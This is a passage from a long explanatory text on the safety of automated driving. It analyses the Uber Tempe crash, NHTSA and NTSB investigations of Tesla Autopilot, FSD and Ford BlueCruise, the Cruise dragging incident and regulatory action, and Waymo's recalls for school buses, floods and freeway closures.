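Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience of doing so. The division's accident record gave little evidence of how its cars would respond to a pedestrian, though it looked reassuring. The cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car.

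No authority had checked the testing programme either. Arizona required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car. An order the governor signed 17 days before the crash called for a written statement of compliance, but only for cars with nobody inside. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments but didn't evaluate them. By late 2019 it had received 16, though 62 developers had permits to test in California, which reviewed applications. After the crash, Pennsylvania issued guidance under which companies testing above 25 mph need either a second operator or extra training for a lone operator.

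### The probable cause and Uber's changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

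Putting the operator first is reasonable if the cause is the last failure without which the crash would not have happened. It is less useful for preventing another crash, because a replacement operator would have had the same dull task and the same lack of supervision. The NTSB evidently recognized this, since it addressed its recommendations to Uber, the regulators and an association of state vehicle authorities. Bruce Landsberg, an NTSB member, called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

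Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018 with many changes:

- The software kept an object's track when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when this would only reduce the force of an impact.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority.
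- Two people sat in each car, and a camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.
- A new safety department, separate from the development team, took over operator training and operational safety.

Uber also limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed a car needs about 70% less distance to brake than at 45 mph, which leaves more room for unforeseen errors. Uber reported that removing the delay hadn't led to more hard braking for false alarms, but it had evidence of this only at speeds up to 25 mph, so it would have had to check again before returning to a road like the one in Tempe.

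## Tesla Autopilot and Ford BlueCruise

Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are driver assistance systems (Level 2), so customers must supervise them at all times, a job Uber paid a trained employee to do in its car. Tesla named suitable roads in its manual but let drivers switch Autopilot on elsewhere. Ford's software allows hands-free driving only on certain mapped highways, and a camera checks where the driver is looking. Each system has been involved in fatal crashes.

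### Williston and Delray Beach

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, hit a lorry turning left across the highway. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. Autopilot was on in both cars. Neither driver braked, and both drivers died.

In its manual, Tesla reserved Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, for highways and other roads with limited access. Both crashes happened on roads where traffic could cross. The software still worked on these roads, although Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect a lorry crossing its path.

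The NTSB blamed the lorry drivers for failing to give way and the Tesla drivers for relying too much on Autopilot. It also criticised Tesla's design for letting drivers stop paying attention and use the system on unsuitable roads. At the time, Tesla judged attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the Williston trip and detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds, or about 1% of that time, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), a report on two later crashes involving Ford cars.

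After Williston, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards to keep their systems from operating in conditions they were not designed for. Tesla replied that such limits don't apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where using it is acceptable. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so Tesla was free to leave the design as it was.

Tesla had a point, since the driver is supposed to judge the situation at Level 2. But a driver who can see that lorries may cross the road still can't tell that the software isn't designed to detect them. Tesla's engineers knew about this limitation, and a car with satellite navigation can check what kind of road it is on.

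### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can order recalls. It began investigating Autopilot after a series of Teslas hit emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 reported crashes up to August 2023 and set 489 of them aside, mostly because another vehicle was at fault, the information was too thin or Autopilot wasn't fully on. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, sorts the remaining 467 into three groups:

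- **Front-end collisions (211).** The Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.
- **Loss of grip (145).** The car left the road in slippery conditions, such as rain, in which Tesla advised against using Autopilot.
- **Accidental override (111).** The driver turned the wheel enough to switch off Autosteer, apparently without noticing. The cruise control stayed on and the car drifted off the road.

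NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

The evidence on driver attention comes from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the front-end collisions. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for more than ten. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's actions, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

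These figures show that Tesla was measuring the wrong thing. The drivers had met Tesla's requirements for engagement and still hit objects that had been in plain view for several seconds. Force on a steering wheel is evidence that a hand or something heavy is on it, but little evidence of where the driver is looking. The figures don't show how often Autopilot drivers look away, because they exclude drivers who looked up in time.

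NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that did a lot and was easy to switch on. When the driver made a small steering correction, other systems paused their steering and then resumed. Autopilot resisted the correction and then switched Autosteer off, which discouraged drivers from steering at all and helps explain the accidental overrides. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver isn't in control.

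### The recall of two million Teslas

Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot on 12 December 2023. It acknowledged that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

1. An optional setting lets drivers start Autopilot with one pull of the lever. With this setting, an accidental override switches off the cruise control too, so the car slows down noticeably.
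2. Off the highway, the car checks the driver more strictly when it approaches traffic lights and stop signs.
3. The car monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot comes on.
4. Drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings lose Autopilot for a week.
5. On two models, the warnings are larger and higher on the screen.

Even with these changes, drivers could still use Autopilot on roads Tesla hadn't designed it for. Tesla made the checks stricter near traffic lights, but drivers could still switch the system on there. The crossing at Delray Beach had no traffic light, so the stricter checks probably wouldn't have helped the driver there.

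NHTSA opened a query into the remedy in April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons. Cars with the update had been in 20 crashes of the same three types: nine front-end collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental overrides. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference in when the warnings began. The one-pull setting was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also released separate updates for related problems, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, and NHTSA wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall.

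The 20 crashes don't prove that the remedy failed. NHTSA counted 216 crashes in the three groups in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month, compared with four or five a month after the recall. The two rates aren't comparable, because the later count was preliminary and covered only cars that had received the update. A proper comparison needs the miles driven with and without the remedy, which NHTSA asked Tesla to supply.

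### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives on city streets as well as highways. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD relies entirely on cameras. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that the cameras had become so good that radar only added noise, and that people drive with their eyes too.

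With the change, Tesla introduced "degradation detection" software, a runtime monitor that should recognise when the cameras' view is no longer clear enough and alert the driver. This is difficult because a picture of fog with a car hidden in it looks much like a picture of fog with no car. The monitor therefore can't rely on the network's misses to detect the problem. It has to assess the quality of the image itself, and the image monitor in the 2026 landing study missed most errors under a frosted blur. If a car also has radar, a disagreement between radar and camera can reveal that one of them is wrong.

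The monitor also has to be quick. Suppose a car travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s) enters fog in which its cameras can see 100 metres, and a stationary vehicle comes into view. Braking to a stop at 7 m/s² takes 60 metres. The remaining 40 metres leave 1.4 seconds for the alert to sound and for the driver to look up, understand and start braking. An alert that comes only when the obstacle is visible is almost useless, so the car needs to warn the driver when it enters the fog.

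NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) suggests that Tesla's monitor often failed to detect poor visibility or warn the driver in time. NHTSA reviewed nine crashes, including one in which a car using FSD killed a pedestrian. It found that the system had not detected common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or had alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses. In these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

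The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later and began work on an improved monitor the next day. Tesla concluded that the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said that a new way of reading the camera sensors, which it calls "direct photon counting", eliminates the problem with glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know which cars had it.

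On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which is often the last stage before a recall. It covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Jalopnik. The analysis examines whether FSD can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reported that officials were examining six further crashes for a possible connection.

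The most recent official document is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July. NHTSA asks Tesla to list the conditions in which FSD stays on, hands over to the driver, or can't recognise the conditions it is in. It also asks for the maximum detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and the time between the first sign of poor visibility and the alert. In effect, NHTSA is asking for the range of conditions in which FSD can validly be used, five years after Tesla started removing the radar. It also demands everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

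Tesla had until 12 August to reply or face daily fines, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news story based on reporting by the website Electrek. The story also says NHTSA is looking into a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. If that is accurate, Tesla made the alert easier to miss when the crashes were already happening.

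Radar would probably have helped in some of these cases, since fog and glare hardly affect it. But Ford's cars had five radars each, and two of the cars still drove into stationary vehicles on clear nights.

### Two crashes on Ford's approved roads

BlueCruise has two modes. The hands-required mode works on most roads with lane markings, at up to 113 mph. The hands-free mode works only at up to 80 mph and only in "Blue Zones", which are limited-access highways for which the car has a detailed map. The NTSB praises this restriction because it doesn't depend on drivers obeying a manual. The restriction would have kept the hands-free mode off the roads in Williston and Delray Beach.

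At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E driving hands-free on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, at 3:16 am, another Mach-E was driving hands-free through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. It hit a Hyundai whose driver had apparently stopped to help a broken-down Toyota, and the drivers of both stationary cars died. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away in either crash, though another driver had just managed to swerve around the stationary vehicles.

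Both crashes happened on Blue Zone roads, below 80 mph. Ford's software had enforced the declared conditions as intended, but those conditions included a situation the system couldn't handle.

### Why stationary vehicles are hard at speed

Radar measures the speed of moving objects very well, but it has difficulty distinguishing a stationary car from bridges, signs and crash barriers, which also stand still and reflect radar. Designers therefore usually want the camera to confirm that the object is a vehicle in the lane, but the camera may be unable to do so at night and from a long distance.

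They could let the car brake on the radar signal alone, but false alarms would soon become a problem. Suppose a car passes 100 signs, bridges and other fixed objects an hour, and its software mistakes one in 10,000 for a stopped vehicle. It would then brake needlessly once every 100 hours. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, this would happen 1,000 times a day, with other traffic close behind. Cars stopped in a highway lane are much rarer than bridges, so most of the alarms would be false.

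Ford's answer was to make the cruise control ignore, above 65 mph, any vehicle it had never detected moving. Ford didn't mention this in the owner's manual. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, could still respond at higher speeds, but only with strong evidence from radar and camera together. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect any current system of this type to reach the confidence needed to respond in conditions like those of the two crashes.

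In Philadelphia, according to the Ford's recorded sensor data, the car was tracking a moving vehicle, probably the one that swerved away, until 1.8 seconds before impact. It detected the stationary Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, with low confidence, and didn't request braking. Under the NTSB's assumptions (braking at 1 g, with 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up), the Ford would have needed about 60 metres to stop from 72 mph, so it would have had to start braking nearly two seconds before impact.

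A list of speeds shows how far Ford's declared conditions went beyond the evidence:

| Speed | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | fastest US tests of automatic braking for a stopped car when Ford built these cars |
| 50 mph | fastest such test by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme |
| 65 mph | above this, Ford's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles |
| 72 and 75 mph | the crashes in Philadelphia and San Antonio |
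| 80 mph | limit for hands-free BlueCruise |
| 113 mph | limit for hands-required BlueCruise |

The Mach-E did well in the tests at 25 and 50 mph. This resembles the takeoff example of Kaakai and colleagues, in which the data didn't cover all the declared conditions, except that Ford also knew that its cruise control wouldn't respond to stationary vehicles at higher speeds. A driver who has read that the car allows hands-free driving at 80 mph is unlikely to guess that it stops responding to stationary vehicles at 65.

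A new federal standard should narrow the gap. From September 2029, most new cars must be able to avoid a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, even at night, and at least start braking at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In one study of rear-end collisions, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

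### Five seconds and a fifth of a second

Since BlueCruise couldn't be relied on to see a stopped car, everything depended on the driver. A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's eyes. If the driver looked away from the road for five seconds without a break, the car gave a visual warning, usually with a chime. If that didn't work, the warnings became more urgent until the car braked to about 6 mph or stopped completely. (On a highway, this fallback creates the same hazard that BlueCruise failed to recognise in both crashes.)

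Looking at the road for just 0.2 seconds reset the five-second timer. A driver could therefore keep alternating between 4.8 seconds looking at a screen and 0.2 seconds looking at the road, and would get no warning despite watching the road only 4% of the time. At 80 mph, the car would travel 170 metres between one look at the road and the next.

The driver in San Antonio came closer to this than anyone should. He was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. These were his last five seconds:

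| Looking at | Seconds |
|---|---|
| screen | 1.4 |
| road | 0.4 |
| screen | 1.6 |
| road | 0.4 |
| screen | 1.0 |
| road | 0.2 |

The system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people who watched brief clips of traffic missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when hazards appeared in only 1% of the clips, which is still more often than drivers encounter a stopped car on a highway.

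Euro NCAP's current test is stricter. To earn a top rating, a car must warn the driver after three seconds of looking away, and when shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within 30 seconds. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. None of the San Antonio driver's last three looks would have reset it. It is uncertain whether the stricter rule would have produced another warning in time, because nobody knows how long he looked at the road before the last five seconds.

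The system had also warned him 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it, when the Honda was about 270 metres ahead on a lit, straight road. He apparently looked up and then went back to the screen. A better timer would have closed an obvious loophole, but a driver who is used to warnings may respond with only a quick glance at the road.

In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking at the road for the full five seconds before impact. A picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators had a man hold a phone in the same place in another Mach-E, and whenever he looked at it, the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera sat below the phone and faced the driver, so it could track the direction of his eyes but not detect anything between them and the road.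 Euro NCAP tests for phones held in this position.

The Philadelphia driver was also drunk. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit. Ford designed the eye-tracking camera to detect only distraction. Its separate drowsiness system relied on how the driver steered, so it couldn't work while the car was steering itself.

### Speeding, optional brakes and the 2026 recommendations

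The speed limit in the Philadelphia roadworks was 45 mph, and the Ford was doing 72. The car could read speed-limit signs and adjust its speed, but BlueCruise could run without this feature, which the NTSB concludes was off. Even with it on, the driver could have set the car to go 20 mph over the limit, at 65 mph. At 45 mph she would have had nearly eight seconds to see the Hyundai instead of five, and the car would have been within the range of speeds at which testers had tried automatic braking.

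Drivers could also switch off automatic emergency braking and keep BlueCruise on. Neither driver had, so the option did not affect these crashes. It is still an odd option to offer, because it removes a backup when the driver is most likely to be inattentive.

The NTSB addressed its recommendations to three bodies in April 2026:

- **Ford** should keep automatic braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, allow less speeding, and make the eye-tracking system add up short distractions and recognise phones in the driver's line of sight.
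- **NHTSA** should require driver monitoring of this quality in all new Level 2 cars. It should also require the cars to record what the system was doing and to notify the manufacturer after a serious crash.
- **The Department of Transportation** should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do.

The last of these addresses the underlying problem. If Ford had based the hands-free speed limit on what the cruise control could respond to, the limit would have been 65 mph. The other Ford recommendations concern new vehicles, so they wouldn't automatically change cars already on the road.

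In its letters, the NTSB (2026) asked for replies within 90 days. During the investigation, Ford said that its algorithms balance missed hazards against false alarms, and that it weighs the risk of false alarms the same way the rest of the industry does. That is probably true, and it is a reasonable defence of the 65 mph rule in ordinary cruise control, but it doesn't explain why Ford should let drivers take their hands off the wheel at 80 mph in a car with that rule.

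The request for crash records grew out of the San Antonio crash, which Ford learned of two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum. The module that should have stored the car's sensor data had recorded nothing, possibly because it lost power. Scrutiny has meanwhile spread beyond the carmakers. In September 2026, an investigation began into comma.ai, which sells a device that adds driver assistance to existing cars.

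### Whether driver assistance prevents crashes

Several studies show that collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, which work in the background while a person drives, reduce crashes. So far there is little sign that letting the car steer and control its own speed reduces them further. If Level 2 systems did prevent many crashes, a few caused by misuse might be acceptable.

The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The study compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. After adjusting for differences such as headlights, it found no lower crash rate in the cars with Level 2 systems and concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the study is weak evidence about hands-free systems or current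 Teslas.

Tesla publishes figures for miles driven per crash with and without Autopilot. These usually include only crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off, and NHTSA notes that airbags go off in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Tesla also doesn't learn of every severe crash, for example when the impact damages the car's antenna. Even with complete data, a fair comparison would have to use similar roads, since people use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile anyway.

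A car with a system that also watches the road isn't clearly safer, because the driver's attention depends on how much they trust the system. Suppose the system misses one hazard in 100, and an attentive driver misses one in 100 of those. Together they miss one in 10,000. Now suppose an improved system misses only one in 200, but the driver trusts it more and misses one in 20 of those. Together they miss one in 4,000, two and a half times as many as before.

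These numbers are invented, but researchers have observed the behaviour behind them. In studies that the NTSB cites, drivers did other things considerably more often with a manufacturer's later systems, which steered for longer without interruption, than with its earlier ones. Owners of Level 2 cars said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and believed this was safer than doing them while driving manually. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer.

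Drivers pay more attention, however, when a system lets them steer along with it, because the car holds its lane less precisely and they can feel that the steering isn't perfect. This only works when their hands are on the wheel, so a hands-free system has to rely on its driver-facing camera to keep them attentive.

### The driver's fault or the designer's

There is a good case for blaming the driver. Tesla and Ford both tell their customers to watch the road. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either Ford crash, and one of the drivers was drunk and going 72 mph through roadworks. Nearly every useful machine can kill someone if a person ignores the instructions, and manufacturers can't prevent every such death.

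This argument covers only one driver at a time, but a designer has to plan for hundreds of thousands, and can be practically certain that some of them will look at their phones. Customers are no better than Uber's operator at supervising automation that rarely fails. In a recent study of hands-required systems, drivers received a first warning for taking their hands off the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, which at 65 mph is about 20 times an hour. A designer can't reasonably count on instructions as a safeguard when drivers fail to follow them that often.

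None of the people who died in San Antonio and Philadelphia were in the Fords. The Honda's driver had not agreed to any risk the Ford drivers accepted when they took their hands off the wheel.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault and the driver 67% at fault for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Model S on Autopilot had run through a junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her companion. The driver was looking for his dropped phone and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla argued that he alone was responsible. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

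Dividing the blame seems right, because the two arguments bear on different decisions. A court has to decide who pays for a crash that has already happened, while an engineer has to decide what to change to prevent the next one. For the engineer, whether the misuse was predictable and whether a practical change would have made it rarer or less deadly matter much more than how careless the driver was.

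By that test, both companies fell short. Tesla could see from its own data that drivers hardly touched the wheel. It could have kept Autopilot off roads with crossing traffic, as Ford later did with its hands-free mode. Ford could have required a longer look at the road to reset the timer, kept automatic braking on, and limited hands-free driving to 65 mph until its cars could respond to stationary vehicles at higher speeds. Drivers would have found the lower limit annoying on a 70 mph highway, and some would have switched to the hands-required mode to go faster, but they would at least have had their hands on the wheel.

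## Driverless taxis of Cruise and Waymo

Tesla and Ford rely on their customers to notice when the car can't handle a road or a situation. A driverless taxi has nobody behind the wheel, so the company that runs it has to decide where and when it may drive. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, both ran such services in San Francisco. Their cars are Level 4 systems, so they must also be able to reach a safe place without a driver's help when something goes wrong.

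### How a company confines its cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Cruise its first permit to deploy driverless cars in 2021. The permit allowed them on certain San Francisco streets between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 mph, and in no more than light rain or light fog. A car can check most of these limits with a map, a clock and a speedometer. The weather limit is harder to apply because someone has to judge when rain is no longer light, and ideally anticipate it.

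Companies start with narrow limits and widen them as they gain experience. Waymo prepares for a new city with closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Its service area in Atlanta covered 65 square miles in late 2025, according to *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). Expanding to new types of road is a separate step. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Waymo ran driverless taxis in 15 metropolitan areas but offered freeway rides in only five.

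The company owns the cars, so within hours it can further restrict where and when they drive. It can remove a road from the map or withdraw from a city before a storm without notifying individual owners or getting their consent. But the cars share their software, so a mistake in it can affect many of them at once.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard, ran into her and stopped. Then it drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

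Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The software was supposed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact. One camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them, but it didn't recognise them as part of a person or track them.

Pulling over after a collision is safe only if nobody is under the car, and Cruise's software had no reliable way of checking this. As with Ariane 5, the designers had chosen a response that suited the failure they had in mind. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape, and San Francisco officials had complained for months about Cruise cars that stopped in the road and blocked fire engines. A rule to stay stopped after any collision until a person had looked at the camera images would have blocked some lanes,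 but it would have protected the woman without any improvement in the car's perception.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after such a collision. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so Cruise could easily have tested for years without encountering the problem. A reviewer might have found it much sooner by asking what the car would do with a person underneath it.

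On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It considered the cars unsafe and said that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had initially shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, concluded that employees had tried to show regulators the full video but had trouble with their internet connection, and that they never mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

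Cruise stopped driverless service across the country within days, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The software fault was fairly easy to correct, but a regulator that relies on a company's own accident reports can't do its job if those reports omit the most serious details.

### Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo says its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. It nevertheless filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, each covering most or all of its driverless fleet. For some recalls it tightened the limits on where and when the cars could drive, and for others it changed the software.

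| Problem | Recall | Cars | Limits narrowed | Software changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Dec 2025 | 3,067 | no | Nov 2025 | more incidents |
| Driving into floods | May 2026 | 3,791 | weather limits and maps, April | in development in May | cars stuck in Atlanta in May |
| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | freeway driving restricted, May | June | 11 incidents in October and November |
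| Entering closed freeway lanes | Nov 2026 | 4,488 | freeway driving stopped | in development | too early to tell |
| Misjudging police hand signals | Nov 2026 | 4,488 | none reported | Sept to Nov 2026 | too early to tell |

### Puddles and floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The water swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

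The car had noticed the hazard, so this wasn't simply a failure of perception. Earlier versions of the software had sometimes stopped in the middle of traffic for small puddles, and SFist, a San Francisco news site, suspects that Waymo overcompensated. That is a guess, but the two errors are certainly linked. Let *p* be the probability that the water is too deep, *F* the harm of driving into a flood and *S* the harm of stopping for a harmless puddle. Driving on then has an expected cost of *pF*, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*S*. Stopping is better when

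p > S / (S + F)

If driving into a flood is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of a flood exceeds about 0.1%. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 puddles in a wet week and five are floods. A detector that flags all five floods and 5% of the harmless puddles would cause about 500 needless stops, and raising the threshold to avoid those stops would make the car more likely to miss a flood.

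Slowing down is a good compromise if the car uses the extra time to find out more, because deep water is still a hazard at low speed. Depth is hard to judge from the surface, and AccuWeather notes that even shallow-looking water can hide damaged road or fast currents.

On the day of the accident, Waymo applied an interim remedy to its whole fleet. It used weather controls and map changes to further restrict when and where its cars could drive, so that they would be less likely to encounter flooded, higher-speed roads. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA reminded Waymo that it still had to describe a final remedy.

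The new limits failed a month later. On 20 May, a sudden downpour flooded streets in Atlanta, and an empty Waymo car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any warning and before Waymo's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes another car that got stuck in water three times with a journalist on board. Under a bridge, she saw other cars getting through more easily in the left lane, but the Waymo drove into the deeper water on the right. The newspaper also asked Waymo how its cars would respond to a flood from a burst water main, but the company didn't answer.

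A weather limit keeps cars out of floods only if somebody predicts the weather in time, and it does not help when a pipe bursts. Taking a low-lying road off the map works whatever the cause of the flood, but passengers also lose that road on dry days. Neither measure can fully replace a car that recognises deep water and stops.

Waymo paused its service in six southern cities that month because of storms and floods. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company also paused service in San Francisco in November 2026, after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Blocking a street is much better than being swept into a creek, but it can delay an ambulance.

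### Closed lanes on freeways

The freeway recall in June followed 13 incidents. On 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes that helped the cars notice closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

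Its filing gives two causes, which could occur separately or together: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A car with the second fault might recognise the cones and still enter the closed lane to avoid another hazard. More training images of cones wouldn't fix this second fault, which lies in how the software ranks two reasonable aims.

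Waymo's software update addressed both causes and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The company also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. It began installing the update on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June.

Despite the fix, closed-lane incidents recurred within weeks. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight involving Waymo cars between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. That makes 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. Without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, these counts can't show whether the software had improved.

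In another incident in early November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The June software had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The patrol cars were on an open freeway, so the improvement may not have applied. Waymo seems to have fixed the problem only in the setting where it had noticed it.

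On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. This limit should work while it is in force, because the cars identify freeways from a map. It doesn't depend on a forecast or on the cars recognising a construction zone.

### School buses and police officers

US drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to the combination of an old rule and a new prediction method:

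1. Waymo had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which included school buses.
2. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do.
3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It then drove on in order to clear the way.

The old rule had not caused this behaviour before the release. This is a serious problem when updating one component of a large system, because evidence about the other components may depend on how the replaced one behaved. To catch the error beforehand, Waymo would have had to repeat its school-bus tests with the new predictions and vary the tests enough to produce the mistaken conclusion.

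Waymo updated the software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 incidents. It had asked Waymo simply to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its update was sufficient and declined.

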